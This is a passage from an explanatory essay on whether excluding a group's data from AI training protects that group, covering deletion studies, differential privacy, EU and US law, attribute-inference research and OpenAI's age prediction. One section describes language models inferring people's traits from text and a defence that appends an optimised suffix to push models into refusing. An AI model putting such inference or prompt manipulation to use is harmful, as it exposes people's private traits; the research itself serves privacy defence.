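The calculation so far assumes that the developer finds every member of the group, which is unlikely when users misstate their ages. Allouah and colleagues therefore measured how much of a group's data a developer has to delete before a model gets noticeably worse at handling that group.

The researchers compared random deletion with selective deletion, which starts with the examples that differ most from the data to be kept. In the simplest version of selective deletion, the developer averages the retained data and deletes the group's examples that lie farthest from that average. The researchers compared the methods on three real datasets. The unwanted groups were comments containing certain swear words in a set of online comments, spam in a set of text messages, and cats in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The table gives the share of each group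 that they had to delete to halve the model's original score on that group.

| Group | Score | Random deletion | Selective deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments with swear words | Share of toxic comments caught | 100% | 85% |
| Spam text messages | Share of spam caught | 90% | 75% |
| Photographs of cats | Accuracy on cats | 80% | 50% |

The selective figures are slightly flattering because they come from whichever of several selection rules worked best on each dataset.

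Randomly deleting a group's examples had very little effect until most of them were gone. Deleting cat examples made no substantial difference until half of them were missing. If the same held for chatbots, a rule that removed a random half of teenagers' chats would leave the model nearly as good at handling teenagers as before. This only partly supports the second view, because the model could still be learning from the group's remaining examples.

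The comments are better evidence that other people's data can carry the knowledge. The classifier learned much of what it needed to spot toxic comments from those without swear words. Its score on comments with swear words halved only when random deletion had removed all of them. Deleting them all also sharply reduced its performance on the other comments, a sign of how entangled the two groups were. However, as the researchers deleted comments with swear words, they also cut the other comments to keep them at five times the number that remained. Part of the final drop may therefore come from a lack of training data.

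The spam results look more like support for the first view, since the share of spam caught fell to zero when no spam remained, but they can't distinguish a model that knows nothing about spam from one that has never learned the label. A classifier has to choose from a fixed set of labels. If the training data contains no spam, nothing teaches the model to choose the spam label, even if it could tell that the messages were odd.

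Selective deletion worked best when the two groups were similar. In a simulation with 1,000 points per group and averages 0.5 apart, selective deletion had to discard 18% of a group to achieve half the effect of deleting the whole group, while random deletion had to discard 65%. When the averages were 5 apart, selective deletion had to discard 50%, and random deletion still had to discard 65%. Similar groups overlap so much that a minority of unusual members accounts for most of the difference between them.

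A developer who wanted a model to be worse at imitating teenagers could delete the messages that sound least like adults. This would not help a teenager who had opted out of training but wrote like an adult, because the developer would keep her chats.

### What the hypothesis-testing version adds

A figure in nats is hard to interpret, and it is only one of many ways to compare distributions. In *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (May 2026), Pandey and Kulkarni instead ask how well someone could tell the edited data from the group's data, which is a more concrete question.

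A tester who sees one message score and has to decide whether it came from the group's data or the edited data can make two kinds of mistake: a false alarm (attributing edited data to the group) or a miss (failing to recognise the group's data). Allowing more false alarms reduces the misses. Pandey and Kulkarni use the curve that gives the lowest possible miss rate for each false alarm rate. In the example with averages 1 apart, a tester who accepts 5% false alarms can recognise at most 26% of the teenagers' scores. With averages 0.1 apart, the figure is 6%, barely better than guessing.

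Their definition sets two requirements, which must hold at every false-alarm rate. Telling the edited data from the unwanted group's data must be at least as easy as telling apart some reference pair of distributions, and telling it from the retained data must be at least as hard as telling apart another reference pair. Any edited dataset that meets this standard also meets a corresponding standard based on KL divergence, so the new definition is at least as strict.

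It also covers more kinds of data. The Gaussian frontier becomes a straight line when the developer measures the distance between averages instead of using nats, so each extra unit of distance from the unwanted group adds one unit of distance from the retained data. Pandey and Kulkarni prove this for any number of dimensions and derive related results for some other bell-like distributions and for counts, such as how often a word appears in a text. They also give rules for combining several kinds of data, so a developer could set one standard for text and images together.

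The extension to many dimensions weakens the example of the 17-year-olds, because a message has many features besides formality and small differences add up. If 100 unrelated features each differ by 0.1, the two groups are a distance of 1 apart, and full deletion removes 0.5 nats instead of 0.005. Someone who defends the second view therefore has to show that the differences between 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds are small in total, not just that each one is small.

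With a limited number of examples, neither random nor selective deletion reaches the theoretical frontier, because the developer has to estimate the averages from samples and any undeleted members of the group still affect the result. Pandey and Kulkarni's guarantee for selective deletion is better than the one for random deletion only if the groups are far enough apart and the developer deletes at least about half of the unwanted group. In the earlier simulation, by contrast, selective deletion had its biggest advantage when the groups were close. The two results can both be right, since a guarantee covers unlucky samples and a simulation reports typical ones, but the advantage for similar groups is less certain than the simulation suggests.

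### From bell curves to chatbots

The proofs apply to simple distributions, and the experiments used small models. Allouah and colleagues trained logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, on the comments and text messages, and a small image network on the photographs. The savings from selective deletion were smaller on real data than in the simulations, and they describe the gap between their guarantees and complex data as an open question. None of the experiments used a language model. A large model might get more out of the remaining data than logistic regression by combining facts from different documents, but it might also detect subtle features of the group that a simple classifier would miss.

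Both versions also assume someone has already sorted the data into the group's examples and everyone else's. They count only the group's own examples as unwanted, so a textbook on teenagers would stay in the data. The mathematics covers regularities and proxies better than descriptions, because a bell curve of message scores cannot represent a sentence that states a fact about somebody else.

The most important missing measurement is how much teenagers' chats differ from the rest of a chatbot's training data. A company that holds the chats could estimate this by training one model with them and one without, then comparing how well each predicts new messages from teenagers. If the two models did about equally well, the chats would have added almost nothing to what adults' data had already taught the model about how teenagers write.

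## The case that exclusion protects contributors, not the population

People who hold the third view can accept nearly everything in the second, but they don't consider it a failure if the model still knows about the group after exclusion. In their view, exclusion only has to ensure that contributing data does a person no extra harm. They regard learning how teenagers in general behave as science, and they think a teenager who stays out of the data cannot claim that it harmed her privacy.

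### The smoking example

*The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) gives the standard illustration. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and the insurance premiums of a smoker called Mary rise. The study's conclusion has harmed her, but her premiums would have risen even if the study had left out her records, because one smoker more or less would not have changed the finding. The same conclusion also helps Mary, who joins a programme to give up smoking.

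A rule could shield Mary from the study's conclusion only by preventing the study from reaching any conclusion. An older definition of privacy would require roughly that. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius defined a disclosure as any release of statistics that lets someone determine a fact about a person more accurately than they could without it. Dwork responded with a deliberately absurd example, which *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (Cormode, 2010) retells. Suppose someone knows that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. A survey of Lithuanian heights would let them work out Gross's height, even though she never took part in it.

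### What differential privacy guarantees

Dwork and others developed differential privacy as a standard that useful statistics can meet. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) explains it by comparing a world where an analyst uses your data with one where the analyst runs the same analysis on everyone else's data. If the results would be almost the same, you have little reason to care which world you are in.

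The formal version compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A procedure K, which includes some randomness, gives ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

Adding one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. The same limit applies to removing it, because the definition treats the two datasets alike. If ε is zero, the record has no effect on the probability of any result.

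Suppose there is a 10% chance that an insurer who consults the results will refuse Mary if her record is missing from the data. With ε at 0.1, including her record can raise that chance to about 11% at most. With ε at 1, the limit is about 27%. Dwork calls the choice of ε a social question, partly because the risks accumulate as a person appears in more datasets. Scientific American's *Privacy by the Numbers* quotes her summary, "if you allow your data to be used, you incur no additional risk". Strictly, that holds only when ε is zero, in which case the output can't depend on the data at all.

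Analysts usually achieve the guarantee by adding random noise. If 1,500 of 10,000 smokers in a study have a certain disease, Mary's data can change that count by at most 1. For an ε of 0.1, the standard method adds noise that shifts the count by about 10 on average, up or down. The published figure might be 1,510, which hides whether Mary has the disease but barely changes the estimated rate, from 15% to 15.1%.

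The protection weakens when several people's records change together. For k people the limit becomes kε, so with an ε of 0.1, changing ten people's records could change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 2.7. For 1,000 people the factor is about 10⁴³, which is no limit in practice. A model could satisfy differential privacy for each teenager and still change a great deal when its developer excludes all of their data.

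For a single person, complete exclusion is stronger than differential privacy. If a developer trains on none of a girl's data, the analysis goes ahead without her, a condition that differential privacy only approximates. The remaining risk is that refusing can itself reveal something about her. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) mentions that some intelligence services are suspicious of people who use privacy tools.

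### McSherry's distinction

Frank McSherry, another inventor of differential privacy, made the argument in blog posts in 2016, including one titled "Statistical inference considered harmful". *Interpreting Network Differential Privacy* (Hehir, Niu and Slavković, 2025) reports that he distinguished "your secrets" from "secrets about you". Your secrets are those that can be learned only if you share information about them. Secrets about you include any sensitive fact about you, whoever supplies the evidence. Differential privacy protects your secrets but offers no general guarantee for secrets about you.

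McSherry's distinction between a person's secrets and secrets about that person is close to the difference between data from a group and data about it. A phone number that a girl has typed only into a chatbot is her secret. Her probable bedtime is a secret about her, because anyone who knows her age can guess it.

Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, make the distinction precise with a mother and son, Ada and Byron, who consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect Byron's, so his answer reveals something about her. If both take part, Ada's health can affect the result through two records, and its effect can be up to twice the ε limit for one record. The effect of the record she submits still stays within ε. Differential privacy limits what her record causes, not what someone can work out about her, and Byron's record carries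 information about her genes even if she withdraws.

*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which concerns the 2020 US census, defines privacy so that an unwanted inference about a person is a breach only if including that person's information caused it. If an analyst could have made the same inference from data about the person's neighbours, it is merely statistical.

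The bluntest statement of the third view also comes from a dispute over census data. Critics had used the data to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and where they lived. The predictions were about as accurate with differentially private data as with the older data, and the critics concluded that differential privacy might not protect everyone's privacy. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) replied that the critics had shown the method working as intended. They argued that inferring that a smoker has a raised risk of cancer does not violate his privacy, and that to say otherwise would "define science to be a privacy attack".

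Bun and colleagues, who include Dwork, add that such a prediction isn't really about the individual, since it changes when the person moves or takes a new name. This argument is weaker, because a woman who keeps her name and address gets the same prediction every time, and a landlord who acts on it is acting on a belief about her.

However, *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) points out that if every inference counted as a breach, a model would, oddly, breach the privacy of people whose data nobody used and whose identities its creator might not know.

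### The reply on behalf of people outside the data

Mary's case suits the third view because the finding saves lives. A supermarket's sales predictions are harder to defend. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* gives the example of a supermarket that analyses shopping data and finds that 90% of women who buy certain products will give birth within two months. Alice, who cares about her privacy, did not join the scheme that supplied the data. If the supermarket sees her buying those products, it can still make the prediction about her. Economists would call this an externality, an effect of a bargain on someone outside it. The other shoppers agreed to the bargain, but Alice also loses some privacy because of it. Externalities can also be good. Google once used people's searches to estimate how flu was spreading, which could help people who had never searched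 for it.

*Big Data Privacy in Emerging Market Fintech and Financial Services* (2023) recounts a similar case, in which the retailer Target reportedly worked out in 2012 that a teenage girl was pregnant because her shopping resembled that of other pregnant women. Target had data on her purchases, but she had never told it about the pregnancy. The paper calls it a "predictive privacy harm" when statistical associations reveal what a person has chosen not to disclose.

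Cormode, a computer scientist, argued in 2010 that differential privacy does not solve this problem. He built a simple classifier from differentially private counts and found that it predicted private traits about as well for people who had not contributed data as for people who had. He accepts that this does not violate the method's guarantees, but he objects that someone who is confident of another person's secret doesn't care whether the victim took part in the study that made the inference possible. An attacker would not pay for a genetic study costing millions of dollars to expose one person, but can use the results for free once they are public.

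An inaccurate model may still harm people outside its data, because wrong inferences can do damage too. For example, an insurer who mistakenly believes that a woman is ill may refuse to cover her, just as if she were.

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, point out that someone harmed by an inference gains nothing from knowing that it came from a general pattern and not from their own record. They could have withheld their record, but if the inference came from the pattern, they have "no hope of preventing the inference by withholding their data". The people who consent therefore determine what others can learn about those who refuse.

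Some writers conclude that groups as well as individuals can have privacy, which they call group privacy. (The kε rule has the same name.) In *Differential Privacy and Machine Learning*, Ji, Lipton and Elkan (2014) write that disclosing one patient's genetic condition violates individual privacy, while disclosing that the patient's whole family is prone to it may violate what they call population privacy. They set population privacy aside because a person cannot easily protect herself when her relatives' data is available. A defender of group privacy would say that the relatives' decisions shouldn't settle the matter, precisely because she cannot easily protect herself from them.

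*You Still See Me* (2024) argues that techniques that protect contributors by pushing a system to learn general patterns instead of individual records can sometimes improve its learning, and so help it draw conclusions about people who resemble the contributors.

*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes consent assemblies, in which representatives would negotiate with organisations that collect data and set defaults for everyone they represent. The proposal reflects the fact that one person's data often reveals something about others. But it lets individuals leave the collective arrangement, so if enough teenagers chose to share their chats, the patterns in those chats would again describe the teenagers who did not.

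### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides agree that a model can predict things about people outside its data, and that one person's refusal to contribute data does little to stop it. They disagree about what to compare a study with. Defenders of differential privacy compare it with the same study minus one person's data, while Dalenius and Cormode compare it with no study at all. Suppose a chatbot trained without a girl's chats guesses that she is 15. It has not harmed her by the first comparison, but it has exposed her by the second if nobody could have made the guess without the chatbot.

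Many specialists prefer the narrower definition. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that 11 of 13 experts agreed that there is a meaningful risk of disclosing someone's traits only if that person is in the dataset. They thought counting accurate predictions about anyone else as disclosure would require a broader ethical framework. The panel was small and the subject technical, so this is better evidence of how the field uses the word "disclosure" than of who is right. The paper also cites an opposing legal analysis, which holds that inferences about outsiders could violate their privacy, although a US law against them might conflict with constitutional free speech protections.

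Jayaraman and Evans suggest a more useful test than either definition. Releasing a model adds no privacy risk if the pattern behind an inference is already public, but it may reveal the pattern if it is not. Teenagers' late bedtimes are common knowledge, so a chatbot that mentions them exposes nobody. But if a link between certain phrasings and self-harm existed only in millions of private chats, a model trained on those chats could reveal it.

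By this test, excluding a whole group can protect its population, at least from patterns that nobody outside the group has recorded, but one teenager's opt-out can't. The third view therefore accounts for individual opt-outs better than for population exclusion. Neither side has to choose between banning the research and accepting every use of it, because a legislature could let scientists learn that smoking causes cancer and still forbid insurers to charge Mary more.

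### Erasure in the EU

The law mostly follows the third view. Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can require an organisation to erase their personal data in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for keeping it. One ground for erasure covers data that online services collected from children.

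Whether this duty extends to a trained model depends on whether the model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store any. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, did not accept that as a general rule. Its opinion treats a model as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people whose data trained it, or obtain such data through ordinary queries. Regulators can order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to erase the data and, where proportionate, the model.

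The Board's test concerns the people in the training data. It does not require a developer to remove the general knowledge that teenagers go to bed late. That knowledge identifies nobody, so it falls outside the GDPR.

An inference about a particular person may itself be personal data. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that this can include opinions and assessments. When OpenAI's system estimates that a user is under 18, that estimate is probably her personal data, even if the system learned the pattern from other people. She may be able to have it corrected or erased. But erasing the estimate would not stop the model from being able to make it again, and she has no general right to make a company remove what its system lawfully learned from others.

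These rights also belong to individuals, which is why *From Clicks to Consensus* suggests that its assemblies would fit the GDPR better if they only recommended choices that each person could accept or change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, including its definition of personal data, so the data these rights cover could change.

### Orders to delete models in the US

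US regulators have gone further and acted against models themselves, but only as a remedy for unlawful data collection. The best-known case involving children concerns Kurbo, a weight-loss app for users as young as eight, owned by WW International (formerly Weight Watchers). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the companies had breached the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) by collecting data from children under 13 without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. Some users had signed up as teenagers or adults and kept their access after changing their birth dates to show they were under 13.

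In the March 2022 settlement, the companies agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data, and destroy any models or algorithms they had built wholly or partly from it. In 2023, the FTC obtained a similar term from Edmodo, an education company, covering models built from children's data without authorisation from parents or schools.

Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement because it makes a company give up what it gained from breaking the law. The company must delete a model built from children's data as well as the records themselves, even if nobody can extract a single child's details from the model. It therefore also loses the patterns learned from that data. But it can train a replacement on lawfully obtained data, including adults' descriptions of children, and the remedy does not require the new model to contain less information about children.

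COPPA has the same limit. It covers only children under 13, which leaves out most of the teenagers who use chatbots, and it regulates information that companies collect from a child. In December 2023, the FTC considered extending its COPPA rule to inferred data but declined because the statute does not cover data from sources other than the child. An inference could still be covered if a company combined it with information the rule already protects. The 2025 amendments instead tightened control over children's own data. Companies now need separate parental consent before disclosing it to third parties for AI training.

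## Can a model infer traits of people whose data it never saw?

A model can learn a pattern from some people and apply it to someone who contributed no training data. Suppose that 20% of the people in the training data have a certain trait, and that 70% of them use a particular phrase, compared with 10% of everyone else. Among 100 people, 14 have the trait and use the phrase, and 8 use the phrase without having the trait. A newcomer who uses the phrase therefore has the trait with a probability of 14/22, or about 64%. For a newcomer who never uses it, the probability is 6/78, or about 8%. Both estimates combine one fact about the newcomer, whether they use the phrase, with percentages calculated entirely from other people's data.

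Several clues together can also support a stronger inference than one. The odds that the newcomer has the trait start at 1 to 4. People with the trait are seven times as likely to use the phrase, so hearing it raises the odds to 7 to 4. A second clue three times as common among people with the trait would raise them to 21 to 4, or 84%, if the two clues are independent. A long chat may contain dozens of clues like these. Rare traits are harder to infer. If only 2% of people had the trait, the same phrase would raise the probability to just 12.5%, and most guesses based on it would be wrong.

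One person's refusal to take part makes almost no difference. If the percentages came from 10,000 people, removing any one of them would move the 70% figure by less than a twentieth of a percentage point. But if everyone who has the trait were removed, the remaining data would still give the 10% figure and could no longer be used to measure the 70%. The model would have to get that number from what outsiders have written about the group.

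A rough figure for how much of the group uses the phrase would often be good enough. If outsiders believed that 40% of the group used it, the estimate for the newcomer would fall from 64% to 50%. If they believed it was 90%, the estimate would rise to 69%. The estimate would stay at 20% only if the model had no information about how the group talks.

### Imputation with and without a model

Survey researchers have studied imputation, the practice of filling gaps in data, since the 1970s. In Jayaraman and Evans's version, someone who knows a person's other traits, v, guesses the missing trait, t, by picking the value with the highest probability given those traits, Pr[t | v]. They use the term "attribute inference" only when an attacker makes this guess with the help of a model trained on that person's record. The model's contribution is the difference between the success rates of attribute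 inference and imputation.

Earlier researchers had claimed that attackers could extract private traits from models, but they had not compared what attackers inferred using the model with what anyone could have inferred without it. When Jayaraman and Evans compared the two, several published attacks did worse than guessing the most common value for everyone.

They then ran a more demanding test on two large datasets, 925,128 Texas hospital records and about 1.7 million US Census Bureau records. They trained a small neural network on 50,000 records from each. The hospital model predicted which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had undergone, and the census model predicted whether a person earned more than $90,000 a year. The attacker had 10,000 of the training records with one trait missing, and had to pick the 100 people most likely to be Hispanic in the hospital data or Asian in the census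 data. The score is the share of those 100 picks that were right. Random picks would score 0.28 for the hospital data and 0.06 for the census data.

Jayaraman and Evans varied how many complete records of other people the attacker had and how much access the attacker had to the model. Some attackers had no access, some could only query the model and see how confident its answers were, and some could read its internal activity. In the last case, the researchers used the complete records to find the ten neurons whose activity best tracked Hispanic ethnicity. Attackers with access to the model combined what they learned from it with imputation. The table gives the scores on the Texas data.

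| Attacker's access to the model | 5,000 complete records | 500 complete records | 50 complete records |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imputation only) | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Queries only | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Full access | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With 5,000 records, the model made no real difference because the attacker already knew how ethnicity correlated with the other traits. With 50 records, imputation did slightly worse than random picking, but an attacker with full access to the model was still right half the time. Another version of the full-access attack scored 0.62 with 500 records, the same as imputation with 5,000, so the model in effect substituted for thousands of other people's records. On the census data, an attacker with 500 records from sparsely populated areas scored 0.46 by imputation and about 0.85 by using the model's neurons.

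If the model is revealing patterns in the population, it shouldn't matter much whether a particular patient was in the training data. To test this, Jayaraman and Evans identified the patients whom the model exposed most, an average of 38.6 per run. These were Hispanic patients whom imputation rated as unlikely to be Hispanic but whom the neurons strongly flagged. The researchers deleted these patients' records and retrained the model. On average, 23.4 of them were still exposed, and another 10.8 patients became exposed. Overall, the attacks were about as accurate as before.

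Deleting the records failed because the model learned the same correlations from the records of Hispanic patients that were still in the training set. About 28% of the records in the Texas data belonged to Hispanic patients, so roughly 14,000 of them remained.

About 15 patients escaped exposure, but the deletion may not be the reason. Retraining a network always changes some borderline results, and the newly exposed patients suggest that this happened here. Retraining the model without deleting anyone's data would show how many of the 15 would have escaped anyway.

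Jayaraman and Evans also directly compared people inside and outside the training set. An attack using only the neurons scored 0.49 on Texas patients in the training set and 0.48 on those outside it. On the census data, it scored 0.88 and 0.89. This is weaker evidence than the deletion experiment because these models used differential privacy, which limits such differences. There was also a larger gap for one attack that combined the neurons with imputation, which scored 0.62 on Texas patients in the training set and 0.55 on the others.

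So a person who opts out of a dataset like this one gains very little protection against inference. The experiment doesn't show whether this also holds when the whole group is excluded, because it removed only a few dozen of the 14,000 Hispanic patients. That is like losing one person's answer in the worked example, whereas removing all 14,000 would be like losing the 70% figure.

The need for inside access also limits the danger from a model like this. An attacker who used only the hospital model's answers, without imputation, did no better than chance, because the model was built to name surgical procedures. A chatbot is not limited to one narrow task, and anyone can ask it to guess the ethnicity or age of a message's writer.

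### People known through their friends

Social networks can have information about people who never joined, because members upload their contact lists. A shadow profile is one that a network builds of such a person from what its members share. Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014), in *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, tested how well one could predict a non-member's sexual orientation.

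The researchers used public pages from Friendster, a social network that preceded Facebook, which the Internet Archive had saved. The data covered 3.4 million public profiles and 11 million friendships. Friendster numbered its users in the order they joined, so the researchers could treat earlier users as members and later ones as non-users. They trained a classifier on the members and applied it to the non-users.

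For each non-user, the classifier had only information about friends and friends of friends, such as how many were men, how many were single and what their orientations were. It did not even have the non-user's own age or gender. The researchers also varied the share of members who gave the network their contacts, from 50% to 90%.

They scored the predictions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when predictions are no better than chance and 1 when they are all correct. They then fitted a straight line to estimate how much the score would rise as the network grew from including nobody to including everybody. The table gives this rise for each group when 90% of members shared their contacts, along with each group's share of the users who had stated a romantic interest. The orientation labels are rough because they are based only on which boxes users had ticked under dating and relationships.

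| Group | Share of users | Rise in score for non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Bisexual women | 16% | 0.30 |
| Heterosexual men | 47% | 0.21 |
| Bisexual men | 9% | 0.21 |
| Heterosexual women | 23% | 0.15 |
| Gay men | 4% | 0.10 |
| Lesbians | 2% | 0.004 |

Non-users became easier to profile as other people joined, but the effect was modest and varied by group. For lesbians it was too small to distinguish from zero, and for heterosexual women it was on the edge of statistical significance. In one setup, the classifier put 52% of non-users with at least one friend in the network into the right group. A program that always guessed "heterosexual man" would probably have done nearly as well, because heterosexual men made up 47% of the users who had stated an interest.

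Sarigol and colleagues ran a related test on members who kept their orientation private. When the classifier labelled a member as a lesbian, it was correct up to 60% of the time, but it found only 2–4% of the lesbians whose orientation was hidden. Gay men were much more exposed. As more members disclosed their orientation, the score for gay men rose 12 times as fast as the score for heterosexual men.

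The difference seems to depend on whom people befriend. Among gay men who were not yet members, the classifier identified about 9% of those with one gay man in every ten friends, and clearly more of those with a higher proportion. A person's exposure therefore depends partly on how much their friends have in common with them, which privacy settings can't change. Being in a small group doesn't always make people safer or put them at greater risk.

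The results may overstate the risk to people who never join a network. Every "non-user" in the study eventually joined Friendster, and such people may have had more friends there than people who never join would. The researchers also did not exclude any population, since they trained the classifier on members of every orientation. The contact lists are themselves data about the non-users, because they record whom those people know.

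Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, later studied relationship status as well as sexual orientation. He found that the size of the network and members' willingness to share contacts multiply each other's effect, so predictions improve faster when both grow. Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice* notes that this does not mean any company is building such profiles, and that Garcia used only basic public information. A company would have more data. Contact lists can also reveal links between non-members. Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, used them to predict whether two non-members who know the same member also know each other.

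Friends' posts can also help predict what a person will write. In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017) collected about 31 million posts from 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts that each of them mentioned most. They estimated predictability, the highest rate at which any method could correctly guess a user's next word from a given set of earlier posts. Predictability was about 53% with the user's own posts, and posts from eight or nine contacts were enough to match that without any of the user's own.

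With an unlimited number of contacts, the estimate levelled off at 61%. Adding the user's own posts raised it only to 64%. Bagrow and colleagues concluded that a platform could keep about 95% of its potential accuracy after a user deleted their account.

Much of that accuracy does not depend on friendship, though. When the researchers replaced the real contacts with unrelated users, the limit was still 51%, because people use the same common words and discuss the same news. Strangers' posts therefore accounted for about four-fifths of the maximum, friends' posts added roughly 10 points, and the user's own posts added the last 3. This fits the view that most of what a model learns from one person's data can also be learned from other people's.

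The 95% figure is for predicting words, not traits. Correctly guessing that the next word is "the" reveals nothing about the writer's health or sexuality. The figure is also an upper limit on what any method could achieve, and nobody built a system that reached it.

Data from strangers can help predict a person's behaviour. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a study by Chen and colleagues of strangers who visit the same places as a given person. Combining data from several of these strangers helped to predict that person's behaviour, though generally less well than data from friends did.

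### Guessing traits from text

A language model can infer traits of a person whose data it never saw by using clues in that person's message. Suppose a girl asks a chatbot for help with a speech for her Year 11 prom and mentions that her mock exams went badly. Year 11 pupils in England are 15 or 16, so the chatbot can estimate her age and guess her country. The model learned the link between Year 11 and age from text such as school websites, government guidance and parents' forums, most of which adults wrote. A developer could therefore exclude every chat typed by a 15-year-old without removing that link.

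Researchers were predicting writers' traits from their text long before chatbots existed. According to *Beyond PII* (2025), language models made these predictions more accurate and made them possible on a large scale. Staab and colleagues drew attention to this in a 2023 paper, for which they asked language models to infer traits such as location, income and sex from real Reddit profiles. The best model's first guess was correct up to 85% of the time. Several generations of models have been released since then.

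A more recent paper, *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), tested models from Llama 2 to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The openly available models inferred traits correctly about 50% of the time when nothing had been done to protect the text. Both the models and the texts differed from those tested in 2023, so this doesn't mean that models have got worse since then. All of these models are more than a year old, so current ones may well do better.

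An average accuracy of 50% is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate guessing would be. It would be no better than a coin toss for predicting a person's sex, but far better than chance for predicting their home city. A comparison with imputation, like the one Jayaraman and Evans made, would also help.

Yan and colleagues ran their tests on synthetic comments and profiles. The people in the profiles don't exist, so a model can't have memorized their records and must be combining clues in the text with what it has learned about real people. A model might have seen the dataset itself in training, since it was published earlier, but that would be a leak of test data about invented people. However, invented text may contain more obvious clues, or more stereotypes, than real text does. *Beyond PII* notes that researchers have few real-world datasets for this kind of work.

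The defence that Yan and colleagues propose shows how much depends on the prompt. It has two parts:

- A program identifies the words that a model attends to most when it guesses a trait, and asks a model to explain its guess step by step. It then rewrites the passages that gave the trait away.
- A second program adds a short string of text to the end of the message, chosen by trial and error to make the model refuse to guess.

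The two parts together lowered accuracy from about 50% to below 5% on the openly available models. The second part requires access to the probabilities that a model assigns to its next words, so the researchers could use only the rewriting on closed models such as GPT-4o. They report that it still reduced accuracy significantly. Since rewriting changes the prompt but not the model, this is good evidence that the clues come from the prompt. A refusal is much weaker evidence, because a model that declines to guess a girl's age may still be able to guess it.

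Developers would find it hard to stop a model from inferring people's traits. Yan and colleagues point out that a request to guess someone's age looks harmless, so safety filters let it through. The guess also relies on general reasoning, which a developer can't remove without making the model less useful.

Photographs can reveal where people are in much the same way. *Position* (2025), a paper about neglected parts of privacy research, describes a trend from April 2025 in which people uploaded pictures of dimly lit bars and ordinary street corners to ChatGPT. Two new OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, often identified the location correctly. They combined clues in the uploader's picture with what they had learned about places from other people's data. *Position* also found that only 5.8% of published work in the area dealt with such indirect inference, so the evidence is still limited.

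None of these studies changed the models' training data, so their results can't show which documents taught the models to recognise a 15-year-old. A model can learn what an explicit clue such as "Year 11" means from descriptions of the school system. Subtler clues, such as spelling, sentence length or emoji use, are harder to learn from descriptions. A model probably learns them from messages whose writers give their age, and many of those writers are teenagers. If a developer removed everything teenagers had written, including their public posts, the model would probably get worse at guessing age from style but hardly worse at guessing it from facts. A rule that covers only chats would leave the public posts in place, so the model might still learn the stylistic clues.

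### Working out who is a minor

A company that wants to exclude minors' data first has to identify which users are minors. Some minors lie about their age, so the company has to infer it.

OpenAI's system for identifying users under 18 considers their stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when they are active and how their usage changes over time (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics they talk about. When the prediction is uncertain, the system treats the user as a minor. OpenAI does not exclude teenagers' chats from training by default, but a company that did would need a similar system.

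An account that is inactive on weekday mornings in term time and active in the late afternoon is a little more likely to belong to a pupil, and anyone could work that out from a school timetable. Combining many such signals with the right weights is harder, and the obvious way to do it is to train on accounts whose owners' ages are known. OpenAI does not disclose whether it trained its age-prediction system on teenagers' accounts, but it says that running the system helps it learn which signals improve accuracy. A company could thus exclude minors' chats from its chatbot's training data while using their accounts to train a separate age predictor.

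If age verification is available on their account, adults can stop OpenAI from predicting their age by disclosing it through Persona, an outside company. They take a selfie or show identification, and OpenAI receives a date of birth or an estimated age. Persona deletes the images within seven days.

OpenAI's two descriptions of the system give no error rates. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* (The Next Web, August 2026) noted that the company had not revealed how accurately the system performed in testing. The best available figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report, which The Decoder and Sherwood News summarised in early 2026. According to the report, the system had classified about 12% of minors as adults. The Decoder puts the number of weekly users under 18 at about 100 million, so the system would miss about 12 million minors if that error rate applied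 to all of them. The true number could be lower, because many teenagers give their real age and OpenAI may have improved the system since.

Age detection also mistakes adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults were getting stuck in the version for teenagers, but it doesn't give a rate. Even a low rate would affect a lot of people because adults greatly outnumber minors. Suppose that ChatGPT has a billion weekly users, of whom 100 million are minors, and that the system catches 88% of the minors but also flags 5% of the adults. It would flag 88 million minors and 45 million adults, so about a third of the flagged accounts would belong to adults. A company that excluded every flagged account would lose those adults' data and still train on data from the 12 million minors it missed.

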